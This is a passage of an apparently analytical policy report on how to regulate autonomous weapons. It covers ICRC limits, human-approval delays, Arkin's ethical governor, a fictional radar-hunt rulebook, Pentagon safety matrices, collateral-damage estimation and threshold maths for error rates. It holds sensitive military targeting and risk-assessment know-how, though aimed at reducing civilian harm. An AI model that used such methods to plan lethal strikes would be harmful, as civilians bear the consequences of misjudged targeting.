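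He sees three ways to handle proportionality. A person can make the assessment using data from the weapon, which is slow. The machine can make it, but current AI does not do this well enough. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians or their property, which makes it much less useful.

Sari's point about timing seems right, and it also counts against Work and Deveraux, because a careful plan may satisfy the Pentagon's policy standard and still leave a legal duty unfinished. But his solution depends on how well the machine verifies targets, and a commander will often have little evidence of that in a new war. In practice, the ICRC's limits and Sari's third option would lead to similar orders today, namely to use these weapons where civilians are absent and to break off an attack when in doubt.

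The law allows some flexibility in judging military advantage. According to the ICRC, a commander who hunts radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. The commander must still consider the civilians near each radar.

### A ban on attacking people

The ICRC wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A tank remains a military target throughout a mission, but a soldier can become a protected person in seconds by surrendering or being too badly hurt to fight.

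Surrender has no agreed signal. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. To a sensor, a soldier who lowers his rifle before raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded people may lie still, wave or crawl towards the enemy for help. It is no easier to tell whether a civilian may be attacked. The law still protects a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell, but if he steals them to help the other side, he may lose that protection while he is doing it, even though his movements could be identical.

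The ICRC adds that sending a swarm of such weapons against troops could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also cites as precedent that most states have banned mines set off by a person but not those set off by a vehicle, and that bans on other anti-personnel weapons have not prevented armies from developing similar ones for use against equipment.

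Deveraux is more optimistic about the technology. He sees no technical reason why a machine couldn't look for an enemy uniform, a weapon and a location in enemy-held territory, and he thinks engineers will probably learn to handle the subtleties of surrender in time. But he says that fighters on foot don't have to be targets, and that the Pentagon could bar autonomous weapons from attacking people.

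A ban would be a real military disadvantage. A small outpost facing an infantry assault at night, with its radios jammed, has an obvious use for a weapon that fires by itself. The boundary would also be awkward, because an autonomous weapon could still destroy an armoured vehicle with eight soldiers inside but could not attack the same soldiers once they climbed out. This distinction will not always look humane, but it is defensible, because a vehicle is much easier to identify and soldiers who have left it may be trying to surrender.

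The ICRC's argument for an early ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons has weakened. The ICRC says a ban would reflect present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects, and would work best if states agreed on it before anti-personnel versions exist. But the swarm that killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 suggests that this practice is already changing.

Ray Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, would restrict autonomous weapons by setting instead of by target, and would not let them decide to kill in close ground combat. His own experience supports this less directly than it might seem, because he was present and himself gave permission to fire. It shows that independent sources can agree and all be wrong, and a machine that required three matching sources would have fired too. His argument therefore works better as a reason to keep these weapons away from places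 where friends, enemies and civilians are close together than as evidence that people identify targets reliably.

### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule when necessary for a mission, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must fire without delay would be exempt. Without the exemption, the crew of Montgomery's fictional destroyer could not have fired in time.

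The figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation. According to ARI, people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, keep improving until about seven, and gain little after that. One of the studies ARI cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. A driver who looks up at the road sees a fairly familiar scene, but an operator may have to work out who is inside a truck from a grainy image, and seven seconds of looking might not help.

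Five seconds may only be long enough to press "approve". Operators under time pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends, which researchers call automation bias. ARI calls the delay necessary but insufficient, and says that operators also need training, displays that explain the recommendation and commanders who expect them to question it. It also says that the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, which seems to undermine its own five-second figure.

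The Tornado shootdown strengthens the objection. ARI says the Patriot crew had under ten seconds, but the British Board of Inquiry put it at about a minute. If the Board was right, the crew had about twelve times ARI's minimum and still accepted a wrong classification.

The law would also need to specify what happens when an operator does not respond. ARI says the proposal would turn fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones, which implies that the weapon should not attack without an answer. A law that only required a five-second pause, after which the weapon fired unless someone objected, would be far weaker. If six drones find targets at once and send requests to one operator, each request may stay on the screen for five seconds but get less than one second of attention. If a drone has lost its link, no operator can use the five seconds to review the attack. Commanders would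 need waivers for the missions where autonomy is most valuable, and might come to issue them routinely.

The better argument for the rule is that it shifts the burden of justification. Human approval would become the legal default, and a commander who wanted to remove it would have to say so and tell Congress. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the right number is five, seven or twenty.

### Turning rules into checks

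Some rules are easy for a machine to apply. A clock can enforce a time limit, a counter can limit the number of attacks, and a navigation system can keep a drone inside a boundary. Even these controls can fail. False satellite signals can make a drone's navigation system place it inside the boundary when it has left, and a cap on the attacks of a whole swarm works only if the drones can communicate or each has its own allowance.

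Rules about target type are harder to apply, because the machine has to infer the type from a sensor reading. Rules about hostile intent, surrender and excessive civilian harm require judgements about what people are doing and why, or whether the military value of an attack justifies the harm, and the same reading can fit opposite answers. Rule-writers can sometimes replace such a judgement with a measurement. "Do not cause excessive harm to civilians" might become "do not attack within two kilometres of the town". The substitute is easier to enforce, but it also protects an enemy radar parked beside the town, and it doesn't protect a family camping more than two kilometres away.

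Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in 2007 to build such checks into the weapon. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It works in roughly this order:

1. It takes in a description of the target and its surroundings.
2. It compares the proposed attack with prohibitions drawn from the law of war, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them.
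3. It checks that the robot's orders actually call for the attack. Without such an order, the robot does not fire.
4. It estimates the damage to civilians and their property, looks for a weapon or aiming point that would keep the damage within a limit set in advance, and blocks the attack if there is none.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in computer simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the site was protected. This showed that software can apply written constraints consistently once it has the facts, but not that a drone could obtain those facts, since the simulation supplied much of what a real drone would have to work out, such as who the people were. If a drone mistook a funeral for a military formation and got its location wrong, a governor that applied every rule correctly would still approve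 the attack.

In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It mainly concerns commercial AI agents, but its definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons. A registry would tie each system to a legally responsible person or organisation. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the system may do, and software would check those documents when the system acts, using the law in force at that moment. For defence, the mission plan would become one of these documents. Someone could revoke the system's authority, which would work as a legal kill switch.

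This would help with accountability, because a record could link each act to an officer and a permission. It would help less with a drone that is out of contact, which can't receive notice that its authority has ended. The permission could expire after a few minutes unless headquarters renewed it, but then jamming the renewals would stop the weapon. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so the architecture remains a proposal for weapons.

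Neither system removes the hardest part of the problem. A check is only as reliable as its inputs, and somebody has to decide what confidence level a reading must reach before the machine treats it as fact. Sari argues that a weapon that holds fire below a set confidence level can satisfy the legal presumption that doubtful objects are civilian, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level.

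### Example: rules for a radar hunt

Suppose an air force wants to fly aircraft past a 20 km by 20 km area of farmland where an enemy has hidden several mobile air-defence radars. The air force has 12 loitering munitions, each of which can detect radar signals, stay airborne for 90 minutes and carry one warhead. In the west of the area is a town with a hospital, and in the south-west is a small civilian airport. The mission and its figures are fictional. A real set of rules would also set numerical limits on acceptable error.

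- *Purpose*: to protect friendly aircraft crossing between 04:00 and 05:30. If the crossing is cancelled, the munitions stay on the ground.
- *Reason for autonomy*: the radars move and transmit only briefly, and the enemy is jamming communications. If another available weapon could do the job with less danger to civilians and tolerable risk to its crew, the commander must use that one.
- *Targets*: only the military radar types on an approved list, and only while they transmit. If a radar falls silent, the munition breaks off. A silent radar can't guide missiles, so the mission may succeed without a strike.
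- *Area*: the 400-square-kilometre box, minus the town, the airport and two kilometres around each. The munitions may not attack a radar in these zones even if it is guiding missiles. The enemy may exploit this, and the commander must then reroute the aircraft or use another weapon.
- *Duration*: 90 minutes from the first launch, with no extensions.
- *Number of attacks*: one per munition, so 12 at most. After four strikes, operators hold back every munition they can reach until the commander has reviewed the results.
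- *Release authority*: the division commander personally, with a legal adviser present and reconnaissance less than two hours old. Only certified operators may launch.
- *Approval*: while the link works, an operator approves each attack after checking the latest pictures for civilians. No answer means no attack. Each operator handles no more than three munitions.
- *Lost communications*: in the eastern half, where reconnaissance has found no homes or traffic, a munition may search and attack alone for ten minutes after losing its link. It then flies to an empty disposal area and destroys itself. In the western half it goes there immediately.
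- *Cancellation*: the commander or any operator may cancel. Everyone must do so if a ceasefire begins, civilians enter the area or a munition's navigation becomes unreliable. Headquarters must assume that a munition without a link could still attack for up to ten minutes.
- *Stop condition*: if a munition hits anything except a listed radar, or harms civilians, operators recall the rest. All munitions of that type stay grounded until investigators from outside the division report and the theatre commander lifts the suspension.
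- *Records*: where it has a link, each munition transmits its position and the signal it matched before it strikes. Headquarters keeps these with the orders, the pictures and each operator's decisions, and analysts examine every impact site within 24 hours.
- *Changes*: the division commander may tighten any rule at any time. Only the theatre commander may loosen one, in writing, and never for munitions already in the air.

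## Can acceptable risk be written as a number?

The rules for the fictional radar hunt said where, when and how many times the munitions could attack, but not how often they could be wrong. Directive 3000.09 asks only for "acceptable levels" of failure. A figure would let testers reject a weapon and would give investigators something firmer than an adjective to hold a commander to. But an "acceptable error rate" could mean any of three thresholds:

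- A *fielding threshold* applies to a type of weapon before it enters service. It limits the error rate that testers expect over all its missions, for example one wrong attack in 1,000.
- An *attack threshold* applies to one target at one moment. It sets the lowest acceptable probability that the target is the right one, and perhaps the most harm that people nearby may be expected to suffer.
- A *withdrawal threshold* applies to the weapon's record in combat, for example two wrong attacks in the first 20.

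A weapon can meet one of these and fail another. A drone with an excellent record may still come across a truck it can't identify, and a drone that passed every test may start making mistakes when the enemy changes its camouflage.

### The Pentagon's safety matrix

The nearest thing to an existing fielding threshold is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It asks engineers to list the hazards of a new system and score each one for severity and probability. Severity runs from "negligible" (less than $100,000 of damage and no lost working day) to "catastrophic" (a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million). A matrix converts the two scores into a risk level, and Pentagon acquisition rules determine who may accept it. For a hazard that could kill someone, the result is:

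| Probability of the accident | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in a million | Medium | The program manager |

A potentially fatal hazard never counts as low risk unless designers eliminate it altogether. Someone representing the weapon's future users must also agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. (The Air Force redesignated its program executive officers as "portfolio acquisition executives" in July 2026, according to the Air Force's *New Defense Acquisition Memorandums Address Industrial Base Reform*.)

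Sending riskier decisions to more senior people is sensible, and a pre-committed risk protocol could do the same. But the matrix doesn't forbid anything, so a programme can field a high-risk weapon if the right person signs off.

The bands are also very wide. If an army launches 10,000 munitions, a fatal error rate just under 1 in 1,000 means about ten fatal accidents, while a rate just over 1 in a million probably means none. Both rates fall in the same band, so the same official could accept either. The severity scale stops at one death, so an accident that kills 200 people gets the same score as an accident that kills one.

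The probabilities come from an optional appendix, which lets a programme divide its accidents by firings, flight hours, years of service or something else. This choice can make a weapon look much safer than it is. For example, if a drone attacks once every 50 flight hours, a rate of one wrong attack per 500 flight hours means that a tenth of its attacks are wrong.

A more basic problem is that the standard covers "mishaps", meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. A missile that explodes in its launcher is clearly a mishap. It is less clear that the term covers a drone hitting a school bus because its software took the bus for a troop carrier, since every part may have worked as its engineers intended. The Pentagon partly addressed this in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that an amendment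 defined civilian harm and told programmes to identify any requirements for reducing it. The plan behind the amendment called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting an attack after launch or adjusting the size of the explosion. But none of the changes Hales describes adds a scale for civilian harm to the matrix. The standard may change again, since DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in it.

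For software, the standard mostly doesn't use probability. It says the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be derived from historical data. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has. The top rating, "autonomous", covers software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing can safely intervene in time. This could include a human-supervised autonomous weapon if its operator has no time to react. When such software could kill someone, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If they leave any of this out, the programme must record the risk as high.

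This is a reasonable way to make developers careful, but it measures their effort rather than the weapon's error rate. A team could complete every task and still not know how often its software mistakes a tractor for a radar.

The standard is more useful on how to deal with a hazard. It prefers designs that remove the hazard, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and puts procedures and training last. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where an error could kill. Most rules of engagement are procedures, so a boundary built into a munition's navigation software would rank above an order to the crew to keep munitions away from the town.

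### Estimating civilian harm from a strike

Armed forces already estimate numerically the harm they expect from single attacks. The American method is collateral damage estimation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires senior commanders to apply it when judging whether a strike is proportionate.

The method has five levels, and analysts go only as far as they need to. They begin with a quick check of what is near the target, then look at precision weapons in general, then at a particular weapon, and then at refinements such as a different fuse. Much of the work is comparing a map with a table of "collateral effects radii", which show how far from the impact each weapon could do unintended harm. If civilians are still at risk after four levels, analysts estimate casualties at the fifth. Suppose 40 people are in an apartment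 building, half of the building lies within the radius, and the weapon's casualty factor in the tables is 0.25. The estimate is 40 × 0.5 × 0.25, or five casualties.

Several American allies use the same method. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) lists schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands that teach its five-day course. Students need 80% on both a practical and a written exam to qualify. It is less clear how well the estimates match real casualties. Defense Daily reports an argument for recalibrating the method, since overestimates would rule out strikes unnecessarily and underestimates would hide deaths.

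Collateral damage estimation has two gaps when the weapon is autonomous. First, it estimates harm *around* the target, and under the 2015 instruction, confirming the target's identity is not primarily the analyst's job. If the "military truck" beside the apartment building is carrying a family, the estimate of five does not include them.

Second, analysts need to know where the weapon will hit, but the crew of a searching drone doesn't know that before launch. Planners could instead run the estimate for every point in the search area and exclude the points where the result is too high. For the radar hunt, this would match the excluded area to the warhead's effects better than a flat two-kilometre margin around the town, but planners would still need to know where people will be that morning.

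### The casualty cut-off value

For some years, the U.S. military compared these estimates with a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, or NCV. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without needing approval from more senior leaders. For coalition airstrikes against the Islamic State, the rule was "NCV = 0".

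An NCV of zero still allowed strikes that would probably kill civilians, but a more senior person had to approve them. Civilians could also die in strikes that met the limit, because commanders can only compare the cut-off with a forecast of civilian deaths. A US report found that a coalition strike in Hatra, Iraq, had violated the zero standard. This was only the second time in 15 months of bombing that officials had admitted killing civilians.

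The Pentagon later told Defense Daily that it had removed cut-off values from the methodology, as one of the lessons of that campaign. The United States therefore no longer uses the NCV, but the idea behind it is still worth considering for autonomous weapons. Ordinary strikes could go ahead quickly, while dangerous ones had to wait for approval from someone with more authority.

A drone without a link can't refer a strike to a higher commander. It can only attack or hold fire, so its cut-off would have to be an instruction to break off the attack. Staff may also come to treat the cut-off as an allowance. If the cut-off is five expected civilian deaths, a strike expected to kill four civilians to destroy one unimportant truck needs no special approval, but it may well be unlawful. And commanders can raise the cut-off during a war.

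### When is a single attack worth the risk?

Suppose that a correct attack is worth *B*, a wrong attack costs *C*, and holding fire is worth nothing either way. If the probability that the target is correct is *p*, then attacking brings an average benefit of *pB* and an average cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The attack is worth making only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

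If a wrong attack is as bad as a correct one is good, the weapon should attack whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad, *p* must exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad (*C* = 99*B*), *p* must exceed 0.99. A commander who demands 99% certainty is in effect judging that it takes the destruction of 99 real radars to make up for one wrong attack.

The rule can also include harm to bystanders. If an attack is expected to do harm worth *D* to people nearby whether or not the target is correct, *p* must exceed (*C* + *D*)/(*B* + *C*). With *C* at 99*B* and *D* at half of *B*, the threshold rises from 0.99 to 0.995. Once *D* is as large as *B*, no level of certainty is enough to justify the attack. Both kinds of number are therefore needed, because certainty about the target doesn't reduce the harm to bystanders.

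A weapon that fires above some cut-off has a ratio between *B* and *C* built into it, even though nobody knows either value and there is no common unit for a destroyed radar and a dead child. An engineer who sets the cut-off at 90% has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. The formula makes that value judgement explicit, so that a minister or a general can argue about it.

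The formula can also be too permissive. Suppose an object approaching a ship with 300 sailors is either a missile that would sink the ship or an airliner with 300 passengers. If the captain counts the two losses as equal, then under the formula he or she should fire once the probability of a missile reaches 51%. The legal duty to verify the target requires more certainty than that. The threshold therefore works best as a minimum, because an attack below it makes no sense even by the attacker's own values, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the attack is lawful.

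Fixing the ratio before the war matters because *B* tends to grow once the fighting starts. If *C* is 99*B* in peacetime and commanders then decide that each radar is worth ten times as much, the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.91, even though a wrong attack does just as much harm as before. With a written threshold, someone would at least have to sign off on the change.

### The problem of rare targets

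Whoever applies the rule has to know *p*, which depends on more than how good the weapon is. In the radar hunt, the munitions could attack only radars that were transmitting. Suppose the air force also wants to destroy silent ones, and gives the munitions cameras that recognise radar vehicles by their shape. The area now contains 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them radars. In tests, the software recognised 95% of radars and wrongly flagged 1% of other vehicles.

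At those rates, the software will flag about 19 of the 20 radars and 1% of the 980 other vehicles, which is about ten. Of the 29 vehicles it flags, only 19, or 66%, are radars. If *C* is 99*B*, that is far below the threshold, and the munitions should not attack without another check.

If all 12 munitions attacked flagged vehicles at random, they would hit about eight radars and four other vehicles. The rules for the radar hunt include a pause after four strikes, which would help because there is about a four-in-five chance that at least one of those strikes hits something other than a radar. But by then a tractor, or a car with people in it, would already have been destroyed.

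With only two radars among the 1,000 vehicles, the software would flag about two radars and ten other vehicles, and the share of correct targets would fall to about 16%, even though the weapon had not changed. Over a long campaign, as the attacker destroys radars or the enemy withdraws them, the remaining flags are more and more likely to be false, so the weapon becomes more dangerous to civilians.

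For 99% of the vehicles it flags to be radars, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 in 5,100 of the other vehicles when 20 radars are present. That error rate is roughly 50 times lower than the 1% in the example. With two radars, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 52,000. Improving the recognition of real radars from 95% to 100% would barely help, since the problem comes almost entirely from the large number of ordinary vehicles.

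Search time matters too. The 1% might be the chance of a false flag each time the software looks at a vehicle. If a munition circles and looks at every vehicle ten times, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag almost 10% of the ordinary vehicles at least once. Only about 18% of the flagged vehicles would be radars. Real errors are not independent, since a tractor that looks like a radar once will probably look like one again, so the true share of ordinary vehicles flagged would lie between 1% and almost 10%. A fielding threshold should therefore specify whether its error rate is per look, per vehicle, per hour or per attack.

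Planners can improve *p* without better software by choosing an area with few ordinary vehicles, such as a closed military base, or by adding a second source of evidence. If a radio receiver also picked up a radar signal from the flagged vehicle, and ordinary vehicles gave such a reading only one time in 100, the expected number of false targets would fall from ten to about 0.1. But the sources must fail for different reasons, so a second camera looking at the same tractor would add very little.

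### Why a confidence score is not the answer

Recognition software usually attaches a score to each label, such as "radar, 0.99". Comparing this score directly with the 0.99 threshold to decide whether the weapon may fire can be misleading, because the software calculates the score from patterns in its training data, and it may have little to do with how often the software is right. Modern image classifiers are often overconfident, so labels given 99% confidence may be correct only 90% of the time.

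Engineers can correct this by calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them until identifications scored at 0.99 are correct 99% of the time in a test, but the correction holds only for situations like the test. Suppose testers show the camera software 500 radars and 500 other vehicles. They include that many radars because they need to measure how well the software recognises them. It flags 475 of the radars and five of the other vehicles, so 99% of its flags are correct. Over the farmland, where one vehicle in 50 is a radar, the same software with the same error rates would be correct in about 66% of its flags.

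If planners know how common radars are, they can work out the probability that a flagged vehicle is a radar. With 20 radars and 980 other vehicles, the odds before a flag are 1 to 49. The system flags 95% of radars and 1% of other vehicles, so a flag multiplies the odds by 95. That makes them 95 to 49, a probability of 66%. In war, though, the number of hidden radars is one of the things the attacker is trying to find out, and a guess that is off by a factor of ten makes the answer badly wrong.

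Unfamiliar objects are another problem. Software that has learned only "radar", "tank" and "truck" may have to give a combine harvester one of those labels, and may assign that label a high score. Engineers can add an "unknown" category and program the weapon to hold fire when it applies, but they can't be sure the software will put every object missing from the training data in that category.

An attack threshold should therefore apply to an estimate of *p* that accounts for the local mix of vehicles and for uncertainty about that mix. If planners think the area contains between two and 20 radars, the cautious choice is to calculate with two.

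### Better than what?

Even with a good estimate of the error rate, someone has to decide how low it must be. A popular standard, that an autonomous weapon should be as good as a trained human, is hard to apply because armies rarely know how often humans are wrong in comparable conditions, and the rate varies enormously. A rested analyst with ten minutes of video will do better than the crew of the Vincennes did during a gunfight. An average error rate also doesn't show the risk, already clear from Patriot, that every copy of the software will make the same mistake.

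Another possible standard is that the new weapon must be better than the one it replaces. This is easier to measure, and it avoids keeping a safer weapon out of service because it isn't perfect. But if the old weapon was unguided artillery, almost any drone will pass. The relevant legal comparison is with the alternatives that are feasible now, which may include a guided missile with an operator watching. Sometimes the new drone doesn't replace anything, because without it the commander would not have attacked.

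An *absolute ceiling*, such as one wrong attack in 1,000, stays the same even when the baseline for comparison is weak. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, and if it is too strict, an army may reject a drone and keep using artillery that kills more civilians.

A cheap weapon can meet any of these standards and still increase the number of wrong attacks, because an army can use it more often. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a month and five are wrong. It then buys cheap drones that are wrong only 1% of the time and makes 2,000 attacks a month, of which 20 are wrong. The number of wrong attacks has quadrupled, even though the error rate has fallen from 5% to 1%.

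The army's commander could fairly reply that the drones also hit 1,980 correct targets instead of 95, and that this might end the war sooner. The drones do much less harm per correct target. But people living in the area are in more danger each month than before, and no standard based on the rate per attack measures that increase.

A protocol could limit both the error rate and the expected number of wrong attacks. With a 1% error rate and a ceiling of five expected wrong attacks a month, the army could make 500 attacks. To make all 2,000, it would have to cut the error rate to 0.25%. This seems better than either limit alone, since it gives the army a reason to improve the weapon before using it more. It also seems reasonable to require that the weapon beat the best available alternative, whether a person or another machine, in the same tests before it is fielded.

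### When should errors ground the weapon?

After the weapon enters combat, its record starts to replace the estimates. If experience shows that a risk is higher than officials thought, the Department of Defense's safety standard requires them to accept it again, but doing so doesn't take the weapon out of use. A withdrawal threshold would set in advance the point at which its use must stop.

A limit on a weapon's error rate is hard to check after only a few attacks. Suppose officials approve a weapon expecting 1% of its attacks to be wrong. If one of its first 20 attacks is wrong, its observed error rate is 5%, but a weapon with a true error rate of 1% has an 18% chance of making at least one error in 20 attacks. Permanently grounding any weapon after a single error would therefore reject many weapons that meet the limit.

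Waiting for a second error makes false alarms rare but misses more bad weapons. In 20 attacks, a good weapon would make two or more errors only about 2% of the time, but a bad one with a 10% error rate would make fewer than two about 39% of the time. Acting on the first error would catch the bad weapon in 88% of cases.

The two rules can work together. One wrong attack would suspend the weapon while investigators look for the cause, as in the rules for the radar hunt, and a second would withdraw it until it is repaired and passes a new review. Suspending a good weapon for a few days does much less harm than losing it altogether, so a fairly high rate of mistaken suspensions is tolerable. The investigators' findings should matter more than the number of errors. One error caused by a flaw in every copy of the software is a better reason to withdraw the weapon than two caused by separate broken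 parts.

None of this works if nobody notices the errors. If a force doesn't look for civilian casualties, its weapon will seem safer than it is. If investigators miss half of the wrong attacks, the chance that they find at least one in the bad weapon's first 20 attacks falls from 88% to 64%.

### Can a number settle proportionality?

Many lawyers would object to this whole approach. The ICRC argues that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective call for judgements about context and values, which "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Proportionality is even harder to quantify because civilian harm includes indirect effects, such as what happens to a hospital after an attack cuts off its electricity. Legally, these effects count no matter how far away or how much later they occur, as long as someone could reasonably foresee them.

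The ICRC also doubts that probabilities are enough to make a weapon acceptable. Designers may be able to describe a complex swarm's behavior only as a range of probabilities, and these hold only if the surroundings are roughly as expected. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a swarm, and concludes that complex swarms that rely on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

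This last argument seems too strong if it applies to probabilities in general, because gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. The important difference is that gunners have measured that spread many times in similar conditions, while a swarm's designers may be extrapolating to conditions they have never tested.

However, the broader objection is right that no formula can determine how many civilian deaths a radar is worth. Somebody has to choose the values of *B* and *C* in the attack rule. Two commanders who agree on every fact may reasonably disagree about whether a strike is proportionate, and a weapon that settled the question by arithmetic would only be applying one person's view, hidden in its settings.

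But numbers can set outer limits. A rule such as "never attack if the chance of a correct target is below 99%" excludes some attacks, but a commander must still judge whether each remaining attack is lawful, and must do so before activation if the weapon will be out of contact. The ICRC itself wants limits on the duration of a mission, the size of the area and the number of strikes, all of which someone would have to write as numbers. American practice also supports setting outer limits. In a written exchange that Savage published in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon said its standards for reducing civilian harm were often much more restrictive than the law of war.

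Indirect harm can be partly estimated too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign agencies to estimate casualties from a damaged dam and from clouds of toxic chemicals. These estimates are surely rough, but they help a commander make a better judgment.

The remaining danger is that staff who are short of time may treat any strike within the outer limit as approved and stop thinking about it. A protocol could reduce this danger by requiring the commander to write down the expected advantage and the reason for the strike even when every number is within its limit.

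### A checklist instead of a number

Some risks are hard to quantify, such as whether anyone will be legally responsible for the weapon after one unit hands it over to another. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Navy's research office, offers a non-numerical alternative. It lists 565 risks as questions, sorted into 13 groups and drawn from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons.

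Some groups of questions cover things a number could partly capture, such as whether tests represent the expected surroundings, or whether a mission is so long or so spread out that it invalidates the planners' assumptions. Others are about organisation, namely whether a human is legally accountable at every moment, whether operators can adjust the degree of autonomy as conditions change, and whether the weapon records enough for a later investigation. One group covers necessity, meaning whether the military advantage of autonomy justifies the extra risk.

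The questions are intended for both procurement staff and commanders. Procurement staff can turn each one into a contract requirement by rewriting it as something the weapon "shall" or "shall not" do, and commanders can use them as a checklist before an operation. For the radar hunt, the question "Does the mission's duration invalidate the risk assessment?" might become the requirement "The munition shall not attack more than 90 minutes after launch."

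The list's main strength is its breadth. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had no Mode 1 identification codes loaded. An error rate from a test range would not have revealed this, but a question about missing codes might have. A list from so many sources is also less likely to reflect one designer's blind spots.

The checklist's weakness is that its answers can't be combined into a meaningful total. If a weapon does well on 550 questions and badly on 15, the total is little help in deciding whether to field it, since one of the 15 might be whether it can recognise an ambulance. A commander with 20 minutes before a launch also can't work through 565 questions, and would need a short version for each mission. Stumborg and colleagues want the resulting requirements to be measurable and testable, so numbers are still needed. Asking whether the weapon reliably avoids protected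 objects is a good start, but a tester eventually needs to know what "reliably" means. The checklist is most useful for deciding which numbers to ask for and for addressing risks that can't be given a number.

The companies that build the most advanced AI models face much the same difficulty. Their safety thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and seldom state a maximum probability of disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, found that research on catastrophic AI risk is also mostly qualitative. It notes that new laws and international commitments call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it down into the failures of known parts. This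 works much less well for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list its possible failures in advance.

An autonomous weapon should be easier to assess than a general-purpose model because it does a narrower job repeatedly. Testers can show it thousands of vehicles and count its mistakes, but that count won't include mistakes against the decoys and disguises that an enemy will invent after seeing it in action.

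## Who writes the rules and approves the weapon?

Testers can count a weapon's mistakes, but somebody else has to decide how many are acceptable and where the weapon may fight. In the United States, several officials share that authority. Suppose the US Air Force wants to develop the munition from the fictional radar hunt, which can attack radars without an operator for ten minutes after losing its link. These people would make the main decisions before it first attacked anything:

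| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The Air Force | Whether to sponsor the munition |
| Before formal development | The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether the design and test plans are good enough |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Whether the munition, its crews and its doctrine are ready |
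| Before a campaign | The president, the secretary of defense and the combatant commander | The rules of engagement |
| Before a launch | The commander with release authority | Whether to use the munition on this mission |

A combatant commander is the four-star officer who runs American operations in a region such as the Middle East. Military lawyers advise at most of these steps but don't make the final decision about the mission.

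### The two senior reviews

Directive 3000.09 requires the two senior reviews. The first comes before formal development, when a service moves from trying out a technology to engineering a weapon. The second comes before fielding, or making the weapon available for operational use. The Department of Defense counts this as fielding even if the weapon is a prototype, so the Air Force couldn't avoid the second review by using an experimental version of the munition in combat.

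At the first review, officials mostly judge designs and plans. Among other things, they must verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force
- the design meets the directive's rule about finishing attacks within the intended time and area
- the design and the planned way of using it account for risks to "non-targets"
- the test plans cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do
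- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

By the second review, the Air Force must have demonstrated to the officials that its crews, displays and doctrine allow lawful use. It needs a system for detecting changes in the munition's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the software quickly enough to correct bad behaviour that appears later.

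The list for the second review doesn't repeat the item about non-targets. Officials may well ask anyway, and tests must still reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But because this is the last senior review before combat, it would be better to ask directly how often the munition is likely to hit the wrong thing.

None of the criteria includes a number, but the directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A numerical fielding threshold would therefore fit into the existing system without a new office or law.

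After fielding, the munition might sit in storage for six years before a war, and the directive doesn't require anyone to separately approve its first use in combat. The combatant commander must use it consistently with its testing and approval, and the Air Force must watch for changes that call for more tests. If the tests took place over desert and the munition will be used over farmland, someone on one of those staffs has to notice the difference.

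### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment, not people
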